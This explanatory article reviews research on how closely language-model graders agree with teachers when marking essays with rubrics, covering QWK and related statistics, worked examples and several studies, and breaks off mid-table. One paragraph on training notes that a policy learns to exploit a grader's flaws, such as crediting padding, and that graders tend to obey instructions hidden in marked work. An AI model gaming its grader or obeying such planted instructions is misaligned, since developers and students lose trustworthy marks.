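# Agreement between language-model graders and teachers when scoring student work with rubrics

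## Rubrics, graders and how agreement is measured

Automated scoring, the use of software to mark written work, goes back to Project Essay Grade, a 1966 system that predicted an essay's mark from surface features such as word count and sentence length. For decades afterwards, scoring software had to be trained on essays that people had already marked. Large language models, the text-generating systems behind products such as ChatGPT, removed that requirement. Anyone can now paste a marking scheme and an essay into one and ask for a mark. Since 2023 researchers have been comparing these marks with teachers' marks, and the results vary widely. Li, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Agreement Between Large Language Models and Human Raters in Essay Scoring*, found published values from 0.00 to 0.97 on a measure where 0 means agreement no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement.

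### Holistic and analytic rubrics

A rubric is a written list of criteria, often with levels or points, for marking a piece of work. Liu, Brew and colleagues (2014) give a short example for a middle-school science question in *Automated Scoring of Constructed-Response Science Items*. A metal, a wooden and a plastic spoon stand in hot water, and pupils choose which will feel hottest after 15 seconds and explain why. The explanation earns a score from 1 to 5. "I don't really know" gets a 1. A scientifically invalid idea, such as metal trapping heat best, gets a 2. A pupil who writes that metal heats up quickly, but doesn't compare it with wood or plastic, has a sound idea without a valid connection and gets a 3. "Metal transfers heat faster than plastic or wood" makes the connection and gets a 4. A pupil needs at least two such links for a 5, and the sample answer adds that all the spoons reach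 the same temperature but the metal one feels hottest because it conducts heat better.

In holistic scoring, the marker weighs the whole answer and gives one overall mark. Analytic scoring gives a separate mark for each criterion. Liu and colleagues had to turn their holistic rubric into an analytic one to use c-rater, an older scoring engine from the American testing organisation Educational Testing Service (ETS), which detects whether particular concepts are present. Content experts split the overall judgement into main ideas, collected the different ways pupils might express each one, and wrote rules for combining the ideas into a score. For essays, the criteria tend to be qualities of the writing, such as organisation or grammar. Both kinds of rubric are common in research on language models. Of the 65 studies that Li and colleagues gathered, 37 used analytic rubrics and 26 used holistic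 ones.

Rubrics also differ in how specific they are to a task. The same essay rubric can be used for a hundred essay questions, but the spoon rubric works only for the task it was written for. *SoK* (Nagl, 2026), a survey of how people and machines grade law exams, concludes that an analytic rubric written for the specific task does more than anything else to bring a model's marks close to those of human graders.

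A rubric has to capture different things for different kinds of work. *Principles of AI use in marking* (Williamson, 2026) explains that "essay scoring", in research on automated marking, mostly means judging the quality of writing in pieces of about 300 words, often by learners of English. Short-answer marking ignores style and checks whether an answer of two or three sentences at most contains the correct idea. The difficulty is recognising that idea in many different wordings.

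### How a language model grades

To use a language model as a grader, a researcher writes a prompt, the text that the model receives. It normally contains an instruction to mark, the student's task, the rubric, the student's work, and a request for the mark in a fixed format. A short program then extracts the mark from the model's reply. Corsi, Abo-Tabik and colleagues (2026), in *Machine—human agreement in marking undergraduate assignments*, used this procedure in its simplest form. Each model read each assignment once, with no memory of the others, and returned a percentage from the list of marks that the university allows. The models were given no marked examples and were not trained on local marks, which is known as zero-shot grading.

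The person writing the prompt decides whether to include the whole rubric, a summary of it or none of it. They can also ask the model to give a mark straight away, work through the criteria one at a time, or choose a degree class first and then a mark within it. These choices matter because a language model produces a mark as it produces any other text, as a likely continuation of what it has read, so the wording of the request can change the mark. The model may also give the same essay different marks on different occasions. Williamson contrasts this with older engines that compute a score from measured features of the text. Unlike a general-purpose language model, these engines are guaranteed to return the same mark for the same answer and to count only the features their designers chose.

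The same arrangement is now also used to train language models. Developers can have a model write answers to a task, let a grader check each answer against a rubric, and combine the verdicts into a reward, a number that the training procedure is designed to increase. The model in training, called the policy, shifts towards whatever earned high marks. No expert reads the answers one by one, so the grader's mistakes become part of what the policy learns. A grader that gives credit for confident padding will, over many rounds, produce a policy that pads. A slightly generous grader gives a teacher some slightly generous marks, but it does more harm in training, which searches through a very large number of answers and favours those the grader overrates. Nagl lists this among the known weaknesses of language-model graders, alongside a preference for long answers and a tendency to obey instructions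 hidden in the work they are marking. How well a grader agrees with experts therefore affects what future models learn to do, and the obvious way to start measuring that agreement is with the statistics that schools use to check a second marker.

### The statistics

Every comparison needs a reference mark, which is a human mark, or an average of several, treated as the right answer. Exact agreement is the share of essays on which the grader's mark equals the reference. Adjacent agreement also counts near misses, usually marks one point apart, though Corsi and colleagues, who work with percentages, allow three. Mean absolute error is the average size of the gap, regardless of direction. These figures are easy for teachers to read but depend heavily on the scale. On a four-point scale, a grader that guessed would often be within one point of the teacher.

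Correlation measures how closely two sets of marks rise and fall together. Pearson's version uses the marks themselves, and is 1 when they lie on a straight rising line and 0 when they have no linear relation. Spearman's uses only their rank order. As Li and colleagues point out, correlation measures association rather than agreement, and it can be high even when hardly any marks match.

Most studies of essay scoring therefore report quadratic weighted kappa, or QWK:

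QWK = 1 − (observed mean squared gap ÷ mean squared gap expected by chance)

The observed figure in quadratic weighted kappa (QWK) is the average squared gap between the grader's mark and the reference mark on each essay. Squaring makes one gap of two marks count as much as four gaps of one. The chance figure is the average squared gap when every reference mark is paired with every one of the grader's marks, regardless of which essay they belong to. This is the expected result if the grader's marks were assigned to the essays at random. QWK is 0 if the observed figure equals the chance figure, and 1 if the grader matches the reference on every essay. Negative values are possible but rare. Textbooks usually give a longer formula, set out in *Evaluating Quadratic Weighted Kappa as the Standard Performance Metric* by Doewes, Kurdhi and Saxena, in which the weight for each pair of marks depends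 on the number of levels in the scale. The number of levels cancels, so the result is the same.

### Two graders and eight essays

Suppose a teacher marks eight essays on a scale of 1 to 6 and gives them 2, 2, 3, 3, 4, 4, 5 and 5. Grader A gives every essay one mark less than the teacher. Grader B gives 3, 3, 3, 3, 4, 4, 4 and 4.

For grader A every gap is 1, so the observed mean squared gap is 1. The chance figure is the sum of the variance of the teacher's marks, the variance of the grader's marks, and the square of the difference between their averages. The teacher's average is 3.5. Four of the teacher's marks are 1.5 away from it and four are 0.5 away, so their variance is (4 × 2.25 + 4 × 0.25) ÷ 8 = 1.25. Grader A's marks have the same variance and an average of 2.5. The chance figure is therefore 1.25 + 1.25 + 1 = 3.5, and QWK is 1 − 1 ÷ 3.5 = 0.71.

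Grader B is one mark out on four essays and right on the other four, so the observed figure is 0.5. Its average is 3.5, like the teacher's, but its marks have a variance of only 0.25. The chance figure is 1.25 + 0.25 + 0 = 1.5, and QWK is 1 − 0.5 ÷ 1.5 = 0.67. To calculate the correlation, we multiply the teacher's and grader's distances from their averages on each essay. The mean of these products is 0.5, and dividing it by the product of the two standard deviations (1.118 × 0.5) gives 0.89.

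| | Grader A | Grader B |
|---|---|---|
| Exact agreement | 0% | 50% |
| Adjacent agreement (within one mark) | 100% | 100% |
| Mean absolute error | 1.0 | 0.5 |
| Correlation | 1.00 | 0.89 |
| QWK | 0.71 | 0.67 |

Grader A is severe, while grader B compresses the scale, marking the weak essays too high and the strong ones too low. Adjacent agreement is the same for both. A's correlation with the teacher is perfect despite its severity, because subtracting a constant from every score leaves the order and spacing of the essays unchanged. B does better on exact agreement and mean absolute error, but neither measure shows that B does not distinguish a 2 from a 3 or a 4 from a 5. If 3 is the pass mark, A fails two students whom the teacher passed, and B passes two whom the teacher failed.

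This difference is partly one between consensus and consistency, which QCA's *Research into marking quality*, from a former English exams authority, lists as separate types of reliability between markers. Grader A has consistency without consensus. It is also much easier to correct than B, because adding one mark to every score makes it match the teacher exactly. No such rule exists for B, since an essay it gave a 3 may have deserved a 2 or a 3, and the mark doesn't show which. *Exploration of the Proportional Reduction in Mean-Squared Error for Evaluating Automated Scores* (Casabianca, McCaffrey and colleagues, 2023) makes the general point that rescaling a scoring model's marks can change their average and spread but not their correlation with the true scores.

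QWK combines all of this into one number, sometimes with unexpected weights. It puts A slightly ahead of B, although A's average squared gap is twice as large. This happens because A's severity increases both the observed gap and the chance gap, so part of the penalty cancels out. The proportional reduction in mean-squared error, which Casabianca and colleagues examine, has no such cancellation. It compares the grader's squared error with the squared error of giving every essay the average mark. If the teacher's marks in the example are the true scores, A reduces that error by 20 per cent (from 1.25 to 1) and B by 60 per cent (from 1.25 to 0.5), which puts B well ahead.

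QWK also depends on how the marks are spread. Doewes and colleagues construct a case in which two raters both give a 9 to nearly all of 1,000 essays and disagree on a handful. QWK is only 0.49, because when almost every mark is the same, little disagreement is expected by chance, and QWK measures improvement over chance. They also show that QWK can rise just because the scale gets wider. If one rater gives three essays 1, 2 and 3 and the other gives them 2, 1 and 3, QWK is 0.50. If both give the third essay a 4 instead, QWK is almost 0.8, though the two disagreements are the same. In *Quadratic Weighted Kappa Is Not Enough for Evaluating Automated Essay Scoring Models*, Albatarni and Elsayed (2026) found that QWK could be unstable or misleading when dataset size, score range and the balance of marks varied. They recommend variants of another coefficient, Gwet's AC2, but the field has largely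 stayed with QWK so far. QWK is therefore a poor guide to which of two graders is better if they were tested on different sets of essays, unless the marks in both sets are spread in a similar way.

All these statistics compare only marks, so none of them can show whether two markers gave the same mark for the same reasons. Williamson's paper, published by Ofqual, the exams regulator in England, therefore treats agreement with human marks as insufficient evidence that a machine's marks are valid. Ofqual's rules do not currently allow AI to be the sole marker in the qualifications it regulates.

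### How far human markers agree with one another

Teachers disagree with each other, sometimes badly, though the discussion so far has treated the teacher's score as correct. A 1997 study by Dracup, cited by Corsi and colleagues, found that correlations between first and second markers on a UK psychology degree ranged from 0.47 to 0.93 across the compulsory units and were lower on optional ones. In a 1990 study by Laming, which they also cite, pairs of examiners marked university exam answers without seeing each other's marks, and their marks correlated at 0.47 to 0.72.

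Agreement is no better in law. Nagl reports a German practice exam in which 15 or 16 markers graded each of 15 scripts on a scale of 0 to 18. They had the model solution but no scheme of points, and the highest and lowest marks for the same script differed by 6.47 points on average. In an American study from 1968, 17 law professors graded the same essays without a scoring guide. The reliability of a single professor's grades was 0.58, and that of the average of all 17 was 0.96. This increase is expected when markers' errors are independent and cancel out. If one marker has reliability r, the average of k markers then has reliability kr ÷ (1 + (k − 1)r), which is 0.96 for k = 17 and r = 0.58.

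Most of the gain in reliability from using more markers comes from adding the second. Ofqual's *Review of Double Marking Research* (2014) describes four experienced biology teachers who marked essay answers from 290 exam scripts. Their marks correlated at 0.64 on average, and at 0.84 when each mark was the average of two teachers' marks. In another biology experiment in the review, Lucas found that going from one examiner to two improved reliability more than adding a third or a fourth.

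Large examination systems monitor their markers closely. In England, exam boards include scripts that senior examiners have already marked among those each examiner receives, typically about one in twenty, and compare the marks. In *Marking consistency metrics*, Rhead, Black and Pinot de Moira used some 16 million such comparisons, most from the summer of 2017, to estimate how often a candidate receives the grade that the senior examiners' marks would have produced. The probability was 0.96 for one mathematics qualification and 0.52 for one in English language and literature. The probability of receiving a grade within one of that grade was above 0.95 for every qualification. The comparison is strict because the boards record only one correct mark for each answer, even where another would be defensible.

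Nagl's survey finds that rubrics raise agreement between human raters, especially when they are analytic, specific to the task, and accompanied by sample answers or training. *Mark scheme features associated with different levels of marker agreement*, from the exam organisation Cambridge Assessment, reports higher correlations among examiners on structured, analytically marked questions than on essays. But raters using the same rubric still interpret its criteria differently, and some remain harsher than others.

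Disagreement between human raters limits how closely any grader can agree with their marks. In *Has Automated Essay Scoring Reached Sufficient Accuracy?*, Uto (2026) calculates this limit by treating each human mark as a true score (the average that a large pool of raters would give) plus a random error. Suppose that half the variance in one rater's marks comes from real differences between essays and half from error, so that two raters correlate at 0.5. Averaging their marks halves the error variance, so real differences account for two thirds of the variance in the averaged mark. A perfect grader, which always returned the true score, would then correlate with the averaged mark at √(2/3), or 0.82, and its QWK could be no higher. A grader with as much random error as one human rater would correlate at √(1/2 × 2/3), or 0.58.

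These are the figures for a real collection, ELLIPSE, which contains essays by learners of English with two ratings on each of six traits. Uto finds an average QWK of 0.501 between the human raters, a ceiling of 0.816 for a perfect grader, and a level of 0.577 for a grader as error-prone as a person. For ASAP, a collection of English essays on eight questions that much of the field uses for testing, the corresponding averages are 0.754, 0.926 and 0.805.

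Agreement between two humans is therefore not the upper limit, although researchers have often treated it as one. Uto trained a scoring model that reached 0.803 on the first ASAP question, where the human raters reached only 0.721 with each other. Part of the model's advantage is that it was compared with the average of two raters, which contains less noise than either rater alone, so the result does not make it a better marker than people in every respect. If the reference is a single teacher's mark, the limit is lower. Under the same assumptions, it is the square root of the correlation between markers, so on the psychology unit where markers correlated at 0.47, even a perfect grader would be expected to reach only about 0.69. The calculation assumes that raters' errors are independent. If raters share a bias, averaging does not remove it, and Uto notes that the true limit may then be lower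 than the formula suggests.

### The 0.70 threshold

Researchers commonly call a grader acceptable when its QWK with human marks is at least 0.70. The threshold comes from operational testing, where organisations needed a rule for deciding when a scoring engine could work alongside human raters, and is usually cited to a 2012 framework by Williamson, Xi and Breyer. Casabianca and colleagues explain it by squaring a correlation of 0.70 to get 0.49, which means about half the variance in the scores can be attributed to the scoring model and the rest to error. This reasoning fits a correlation better than it fits QWK. Grader A, for example, has a QWK of 0.71 even though its correlation is 1 and its scores contain no random error. Liu and colleagues call the choice of such cut-offs "rather arbitrary". For their own low-stakes science questions, they instead used verbal labels, in which 0.41 to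 0.60 is moderate agreement and 0.61 to 0.80 is good.

On its own, the rule would accept grader A, which gets every mark wrong, and reject grader B, which gets half of them right. The 2012 framework has companion rules that catch grader A, but studies that quote only the threshold lose this protection. One rule requires the grader's average to differ from the human average by less than 0.15 standard deviations; A's differs by about 0.89. Another requires machine-human agreement to be no more than 0.10 below agreement between two humans, which makes some allowance for how hard the work is to mark. On ELLIPSE, a grader with a QWK of 0.45 would satisfy that rule despite being far below the 0.70 threshold.

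Whether a model meets the threshold can also depend on how the human marks are combined. Doewes and colleagues trained the same kind of scoring model on ASAP essays, changing only how they combined the two human marks. On the third question, the model fell short of the threshold at 0.675 when they averaged the marks, but passed at 0.702 when they added them.

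## Sixty-five studies of essay scoring, 2022 to August 2025

Li and colleagues searched education, psychology and engineering databases for studies that compared a language model's essay marks with human marks. They found 291 records this way and 18 more by hand. After removing duplicates, they read 248 abstracts and 106 full papers, and kept 65 studies. Each study had to be in English, date from January 2022 to August 2025, and report at least one numerical measure of agreement. They did not require journal publication, and 17 of the 65 are preprints. They left out older language models such as BERT, which can score essays only after training on marked ones.

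Most of the studies concern essays written in English for language learning. Students wrote in English in 53 studies, in Chinese in six, and in Turkish, Arabic, German and Russian in one each. The writers were undergraduates in 24 studies, secondary pupils in 19 and primary pupils in only three. The task belonged to language learning in 55 studies, and the essay tested knowledge of a subject such as physics in just seven. The results are therefore better evidence of how models judge writing than of how they judge knowledge. They also come mostly from two OpenAI models that newer ones have since replaced, GPT-4 (32 studies) and GPT-3.5 (22). Claude was used in five studies and Gemini in three.

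Li and colleagues did not average the results across studies. They took QWK from 38 studies and a correlation from 22, while the other five used measures that convert to neither. Many studies also produced dozens of figures, for different prompts, models or criteria. Some authors published all of them, some only an average, and some only the highest. An overall average would have mixed typical results with best ones, so Li and colleagues recorded the range wherever a study reported several figures. They had also planned to record whether each team had refined its prompt or trained its model further on marked essays, but dropped this because the papers so often left it unclear.

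### The ends of the range

QWK values ranged from 0.00 to 0.97, but most were above 0.30, and many were below the 0.70 threshold. Correlations ranged from 0.05 to 0.91, with many between 0.50 and 0.80.

The 0.97 comes from Oketch, Lalor and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging the LLM Accessibility Divide*, who tested nine models on two public essay collections. Llama 3, an open model from Meta, reached it after seeing three marked examples. But the same table gives a Pearson correlation of only 0.55 for that model, and the two figures cannot describe the same marks. The formula for QWK can be rewritten as

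QWK = 2rst ÷ (s² + t² + d²)

where r is the correlation, s and t are the standard deviations of the two sets of marks, and d is the difference between their averages. Since s² + t² is never smaller than 2st, a positive QWK can never be larger than r.

A likely explanation is that Oketch and colleagues calculated the correlation after putting all marks on a common scale, but calculated QWK on the original scales with the essay sets mixed together. Some of those scales run from 0 to 3 and one runs from 0 to 60. Suppose a teacher gives two essays 1 and 3 out of 4, and two others 30 and 50 out of 60, and a grader gives them 2, 2, 40 and 40. The grader's marks don't separate the better essay from the worse one in either set, yet QWK over all four essays is 0.93 because the marks are much higher on the 60-point scale for both teacher and grader. The table's row for Llama 2 with no examples also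 fits this explanation, with a QWK of 0.86 and a correlation of 0.05.

The lowest correlation comes from *Investigating the Efficacy of Large Language Models in Reflective Assessment Methods* (Masikisiki, Marivate and Hlophe, 2023), which used 17 reflective essays by medical students in Pretoria, marked from 1 to 4. Scores from one of the smaller models, with 30 billion parameters, correlated with the markers' scores at 0.05. ChatGPT's correlation was 0.58 when the prompt described the score levels and 0.83 when it also contained sample essays. With only 17 essays, the 95 per cent confidence interval around 0.58 runs from about 0.14 to 0.83. The table also lists an impossible correlation of 1.59 for Google's Bard.

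Agreement can vary nearly as widely within a single careful study. Lee, Cai and colleagues (2024), in *Unleashing Large Language Models' Proficiency in Zero-shot Essay Scoring*, tested four models on ASAP and on TOEFL11, a collection of 12,100 essays from the TOEFL test of academic English. Average QWK ranged from 0.03 to 0.59, depending on the model, the collection and the prompting method. Their plain prompt asked for reasons followed by one overall mark. In their own method, ChatGPT first turns the raters' guidelines into separate criteria. The grader then scores each criterion in a separate conversation, quoting relevant passages from the essay before giving a mark. A program averages these marks and rescales the averages so that the weakest essay gets the lowest mark on the scale and the strongest gets the highest.

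On ASAP, this raised agreement from 0.21 to 0.56 for a 13-billion-parameter version of Llama 2, but only from 0.41 to 0.43 for ChatGPT. Stretching the marks directly counters compression, but it makes each essay's mark depend on the other essays in the batch.

### The first studies

Mizumoto and Eguchi (2023), in *Exploring the Potential of Using an AI Language Model*, were among the first to try a general-purpose model as a grader. They used text-davinci-003, a model from OpenAI's GPT-3 family, to mark all 12,100 TOEFL11 essays. Its marks matched the reference marks on 54 per cent of the essays and were within one level on 89 per cent. Combining the model's marks with measures of vocabulary, syntax and cohesion gave a QWK of 0.61. Mizumoto and Eguchi concluded that such a model could support human markers.

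Their approach did not work well with other models. Lee and colleagues tried it with four of them on 1,100 essays from the same collection, and average QWK ranged from 0.06 to 0.26. A version of ChatGPT newer than text-davinci-003 had the highest average. These results are not directly comparable with the earlier 0.61, which included the extra language measures, but they show that a newer model did not guarantee close agreement.

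*Rating Short L2 Essays on the CEFR Scale with GPT-4* (Yancey, LaFlair and colleagues, 2023) came from researchers at Duolingo, whose English test gives people five minutes to write a short essay. The CEFR is a European scale of language proficiency with six levels, from A1 to C2. When given no marked examples, neither GPT-3.5 nor GPT-4 agreed with the human rater better than a simple program that used only the number of characters. Both models compressed their ratings, putting most essays in the two middle levels.

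Yancey and colleagues found that GPT-4's QWK rose to 0.81 when they added one marked example for each rating category to the prompt. Duolingo's own scoring engine, trained on hundreds of thousands of essays, reached 0.84, and two human raters reached 0.87 with each other. More examples did not improve GPT-4's agreement significantly, and GPT-3.5 improved much less than GPT-4. The researchers also tried adding a detailed rubric and, in a separate test, asking for reasons before the mark. Each helped substantially when the prompt had no examples, but hardly at all when it had some.

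All three QWK values are probably higher than they would be among ordinary test-takers. The researchers chose essays evenly across estimated levels to represent the top and bottom of the scale well, and a wider spread of quality tends to raise QWK. This applies to the language model, the trained engine and the human raters alike, so their ranking is more trustworthy than the values.

### Turkish e-mails and Italian projects

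Two studies from 2025 reached almost opposite results with similar methods. In both, models scored student writing in a language other than English, using a rubric with several criteria and no marked examples. Aydın, Kışla and colleagues found good agreement on e-mails by learners of Turkish (*Automated scoring in the era of artificial intelligence*, 2025). Gaggioli, Casaburi and colleagues found essentially none on projects by psychology students in Milan (*Assessing the Reliability and Validity of Large Language Models for Automated Assessment*, 2025). Only the Turkish study is among the 65.

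| | Turkish e-mails | Italian projects |
|---|---|---|
| Task | Complain about a tour, in at least 125 words | Design a psychological intervention, in 2,500 to 3,000 words |
| Number of essays | 590 | 67 |
| Criteria | Task completion, coherence, grammar, vocabulary, spelling and punctuation, format | Pertinence, coherence, originality, feasibility |
| Human reference | One rater per essay, from a group of 20 | Two raters, with no record of their agreement |
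| Average human mark | 6.1 out of 10 | 26.3 out of 30 |
| Standard deviation of human marks | 2.4 | 2.2 |
| Models | GPT-4o | Claude 3.5 Sonnet, DeepSeek Prover v2, Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4, Mistral Small 3.1 |
| QWK | 0.72 | −0.04 to 0.02 |

GPT-4o's marks for the Turkish e-mails had nearly the same average and spread as the human marks, so it was neither severe nor lenient overall. But 15 per cent of its marks differed from the human rater's by more than 2.5 points out of 10. Agreement was weaker on individual criteria than on the total, with correlations ranging from 0.44 for format to 0.65 for task completion. Aydın and colleagues also checked whether the gap between model and human marks depended on which of the 20 raters had marked the essay. Differences between raters accounted for about a third of the variation in the gap, and the raters' experience, gender and self-described leniency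 explained little of it. Some of the disagreement therefore reflects differences among the human raters, which could not be averaged out because each essay had only one human mark.

The human graders and the models all gave the Italian projects high marks. Half of the human totals were between 25 and 28, and the models' marks were even closer together. Claude's marks averaged 29.1, with a standard deviation of 0.57. Claude was so lenient and used so little of the scale that, by the formula above, its QWK could not have been higher than 0.19 even if its marks had correlated perfectly with the human ones. For Mistral's model, whose average was second closest to the human average, the same limit is 0.59. Low QWK alone is therefore weak evidence about whether the models could tell good projects from poor ones. The correlations are better evidence because leniency and an evenly compressed scale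 don't affect them. For total marks, they averaged between −0.03 and 0.03.

Gaggioli and colleagues had each model mark every project three times. The average marks barely changed between runs, but the order of the projects did. Gemini's correlation with the human marks, for example, was 0.12 in the first run and −0.14 in the third. They measured agreement between the runs with Kendall's W, which is 1 when the rankings are identical and averages about 0.33 for three unrelated rankings. For total marks, W was between 0.13 and 0.42, and none of the values was statistically significant.

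Tied marks make W hard to interpret here. GPT-4 gave every project full marks for pertinence in all three runs, yet its W on that criterion was 0.00. The low values show that the models did not rank these projects reliably, but the marks themselves changed less than those values suggest.

The best-documented difference between the two studies is the narrower spread of quality in the Italian projects. The standard deviation of the human marks was 7 per cent of the scale for those projects and 24 per cent for the Turkish e-mails. Duolingo's data show the same effect with one model and one task. GPT-4's QWK was lowest, at 0.66, for Telugu speakers, whose essays had the smallest spread of human marks. Part of the difference between language groups disappeared once Yancey and colleagues adjusted for spread.

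A standard correction for restricted range gives a rough estimate of the effect. If the Turkish e-mails had varied as little as the Italian projects, relative to the scale, the correlation of 0.73 would have dropped to about 0.3. This assumes that a tenth of the scale means the same difference in quality in both studies, which is doubtful. Still, it suggests that narrow spread explains much of the contrast but not all of it, since the Italian correlations were close to zero for all five models. The Italian results, from only 67 projects, are consistent with weak agreement but not with agreement as strong as in the Turkish study.

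Unreliable human marks could explain some of the remaining disagreement. Two experts marked each Italian project, but nobody recorded who gave which mark, so we cannot know how often they agreed. The human marks are unlikely to be the only problem, though, because the models also hardly agreed with one another. The highest rank correlation between any two models was 0.49, and Gemini's correlations with the other four ranged from −0.05 to 0.15.

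Gaggioli and colleagues' data give little support to their suggestion that the models struggle with criteria that need knowledge of the subject and its context, namely pertinence and feasibility. The models' marks for coherence, which a model might judge from the structure of the text, correlated with the human marks at −0.12 to 0.01, no better than their marks for feasibility at −0.07 to 0.17. The models agreed with one another more on coherence and originality, but several of them gave almost the same mark to every project on the other two criteria, which lowers W. The only significant correlation with human marks was 0.27, for Claude's marks on originality, and one significant result out of 21 is about what chance would produce.

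Other explanations are conjecture, because the studies differ in several ways at once. The projects were about twenty times as long as the minimum for the e-mails, and nobody tested shorter versions. The models also received a slightly different rubric from the Italian raters. Their prompt divided the coherence scale differently and told them to "acknowledge attempts at innovation, even if imperfect", which may have encouraged high marks. The choice of model is a less likely cause, since five models from five companies all failed, although one of them, DeepSeek Prover v2, was an odd choice for essays because it was built to prove theorems. The fact that the essays were not in English does not explain the failure by itself, given the Turkish result.

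### Reporting the best result

Published figures are too high when researchers try several prompts or models on the same essays and report only the best, partly because the best result owes something to luck. Suppose ten prompts each have a true correlation of 0.50 with human marks, and a researcher tests them on 67 essays. The typical sampling error is about 0.09. If the ten errors were independent, the best result would average about 0.64, or about 0.55 with 590 essays. In practice the errors are correlated because every prompt is tested on the same essays, which reduces the inflation but doesn't eliminate it. Researchers can avoid it by choosing the prompt on one set of essays and reporting agreement on another.

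Even when one setup really is better, its result poorly predicts the agreement a teacher would get with a different one. Lee and colleagues published results for all 20 of their combinations of model, method and collection. The best had an average QWK of 0.59, while the mean of the 20 was 0.36. Had they reported only the best, the synthesis would have recorded 0.59 instead of a range from 0.03 to 0.59. Li and colleagues suspect that computer scientists are more inclined to report the best case, while researchers in education and languages are more inclined to report everything.

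Leaving out awkward essays has a similar effect. When Aydın and colleagues removed the e-mails on which GPT-4o and the rater differed by four points or more, QWK rose from 0.72 to 0.76. Removing the largest disagreements was almost bound to raise it. They reported both figures, and 0.72 is the one to compare with other studies.

### Newer models, rubrics, examples and public essays

Li and colleagues noticed that agreement was usually higher with GPT-4 than with GPT-3.5, with detailed rubrics and marked examples, and on public collections such as ASAP and TOEFL11. They warn against treating these patterns as causal. The studies differ in many ways at once, and a team that writes a detailed rubric may also have better-trained raters or essays of more varied quality. To measure the rubric's effect, researchers have to change only the rubric.

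Some of the studies examined individual factors, and their results don't always agree. Marked examples made a large difference to GPT-4's scoring in a study at Duolingo. But *Comparing GPT-based approaches in automated writing evaluation* (Liu, Lu and Qi, 2025) found no clear advantage from them, though GPT-4 outperformed GPT-3.5. Yoshida (2025) found that three of four models scored about as accurately with a simplified rubric as with a detailed one.

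The advantage of public collections is harder to interpret. Their essays may vary more in quality than those of a single class, and their raters may have had more training. ASAP has also been online since 2012, so models may have been trained on its essays, and perhaps on the marks. The advantage is not universal, either. The Turkish e-mails came from the Yunus Emre Institute, which promotes Turkish teaching abroad, rather than from a public collection, yet they produced a higher QWK than any of the averages Lee and colleagues obtained on public essays. Li and colleagues propose an analysis of public collections alone, where the tasks and human marks would be the same across studies. That would make it easier to isolate the effect of a prompt or a model, but it would not show how well the result applies to a classroom.

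## Thirty-seven German teachers and five models

The Turkish and Italian studies had only one or two human marks for each piece of work. For *Can AI grade your essays?* (2025), Seßler, Fürstenberg and colleagues recruited 37 teachers from different German schools and collected three to seven sets of marks for each essay. They compared the teachers with five models on ten criteria and concluded that the models judge the language of a story better than its content.

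### Twenty stories and a short prompt

The essays were school assignments from a Gymnasium, the most academic type of German secondary school, and a Realschule, an intermediate type. Ten pupils in Year 7 wrote a story based on Goethe's ballad "The Sorcerer's Apprentice", and ten in Year 8 wrote one inspired by two Edward Hopper paintings. The researchers gave each teacher three stories. On average, 5.45 teachers marked each story, and the mean of their marks is its reference mark.

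The rubric is a list of ten statements, and the marker rates how far each one applies on a scale from 1 to 6. Five concern content: the headline, the introduction, the main part, the conclusion and the logic of the plot. Four concern language: vivid wording; direct speech and inner monologue; expression and sentence structure; and spelling and punctuation. The tenth is an overall judgement. Seßler and colleagues took the criteria from feedback teachers had given on stories of this kind. They did not describe the levels or explain how an introduction that deserves a 3 differs from one that deserves a 4.

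The models were GPT-3.5, GPT-4 (specifically, the May 2024 version of GPT-4o) and o1 from OpenAI, LLaMA 3 from Meta, and Mixtral from the French company Mistral. The prompt, only a few lines long, told the model that it was a teacher and that a 13-year-old had written the essay, listed the criteria, and asked only for a number from 1 to 6 for each. It included no marked examples and did not describe the assignment or mention that the Year 7 pupils were working from Goethe's ballad. Each model marked every story ten times, in a new conversation each time, and the researchers averaged the ten marks.

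### Agreement, consistency and leniency

The last three columns of this table give the Spearman correlation between each OpenAI model's marks and the teachers' marks.

| Criterion | Type | Teachers' average | o1's average | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 | o1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overall | both | 3.65 | 4.41 | 0.42 | 0.58 | 0.74 |
| Headline | content | 3.61 | 4.96 | −0.01 | 0.16 | 0.70 |
| Introduction | content | 3.85 | 4.87 | 0.31 | 0.33 | 0.13 |
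| Main part | content | 3.77 | 4.78 | 0.28 | 0.39 | 0.47 |
| Conclusion | content | 3.76 | 4.54 | 0.45 | 0.45 | 0.71 |
| Plot logic | content | 3.93 | 5.19 | 0.43 | 0.59 | 0.61 |
| Vivid wording | language | 3.99 | 4.78 | 0.48 | 0.68 | 0.74 |
| Direct speech | language | 3.71 | 4.42 | 0.14 | 0.52 | 0.81 |
| Expression | language | 3.74 | 4.11 | 0.52 | 0.63 | 0.68 |
| Spelling | language | 3.43 | 2.91 | 0.73 | 0.85 | 0.81 |

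None of the correlations for LLaMA 3 or Mixtral was statistically significant. Their marks for the same essay were also inconsistent from run to run. Seßler and colleagues measured consistency across the ten runs with the intraclass correlation, which is 1 when repeated marks are identical and about 0 when marks for the same essay are no more alike than marks for different essays. It was 0.84 for GPT-3.5, 0.80 for o1 and 0.73 for GPT-4, but −0.04 for LLaMA 3 and 0.01 for Mixtral. LLaMA 3's average overall mark, 3.55, was close to the teachers' 3.65, but only because random marks tend to average near the middle of the scale.

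Averaging ten runs also helps the better models, because it removes most of the random variation in their marks. If o1's consistency of 0.80 applies to single runs of the overall mark, a teacher who ran o1 only once could expect a correlation of about 0.67 instead of 0.74.

GPT-4, o1 and Mixtral gave significantly higher overall marks than the teachers. o1 was most lenient on content, where its marks averaged 1.1 points above the teachers'. On language the difference was 0.3 points, and on spelling o1 was half a point harsher than the teachers, though with 20 essays this could be chance. Studies of public essay collections have also found that models mark grammar harshly. Seßler and colleagues treat the smaller differences on language as further evidence that the models judge it better, but a small difference in average marks doesn't show that a model can rank essays well.

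Because o1 marked leniently, its overall marks agree with the teachers' much less closely than one would expect from the correlation of 0.74. Seßler and colleagues do not report QWK, but calculating it from the correlation, the two spreads and the difference in averages gives roughly 0.49. For plot logic, where o1's marks averaged 1.26 points higher than the teachers', the same calculation gives about 0.26.

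### Which criteria went with the overall mark

Seßler and colleagues also calculated the correlation between each criterion's marks and the overall mark, separately for the teachers and for each model.

| Criterion | Teachers | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 | o1 | LLaMA 3 | Mixtral |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Headline | 0.71 | 0.86 | 0.75 | 0.68 | 0.37 | 0.14 |
| Introduction | 0.73 | 0.94 | 0.93 | 0.61 | 0.41 | 0.52 |
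| Main part | 0.88 | 0.95 | 0.83 | 0.88 | 0.71 | 0.53 |
| Conclusion | 0.74 | 0.93 | 0.75 | 0.66 | 0.55 | 0.38 |
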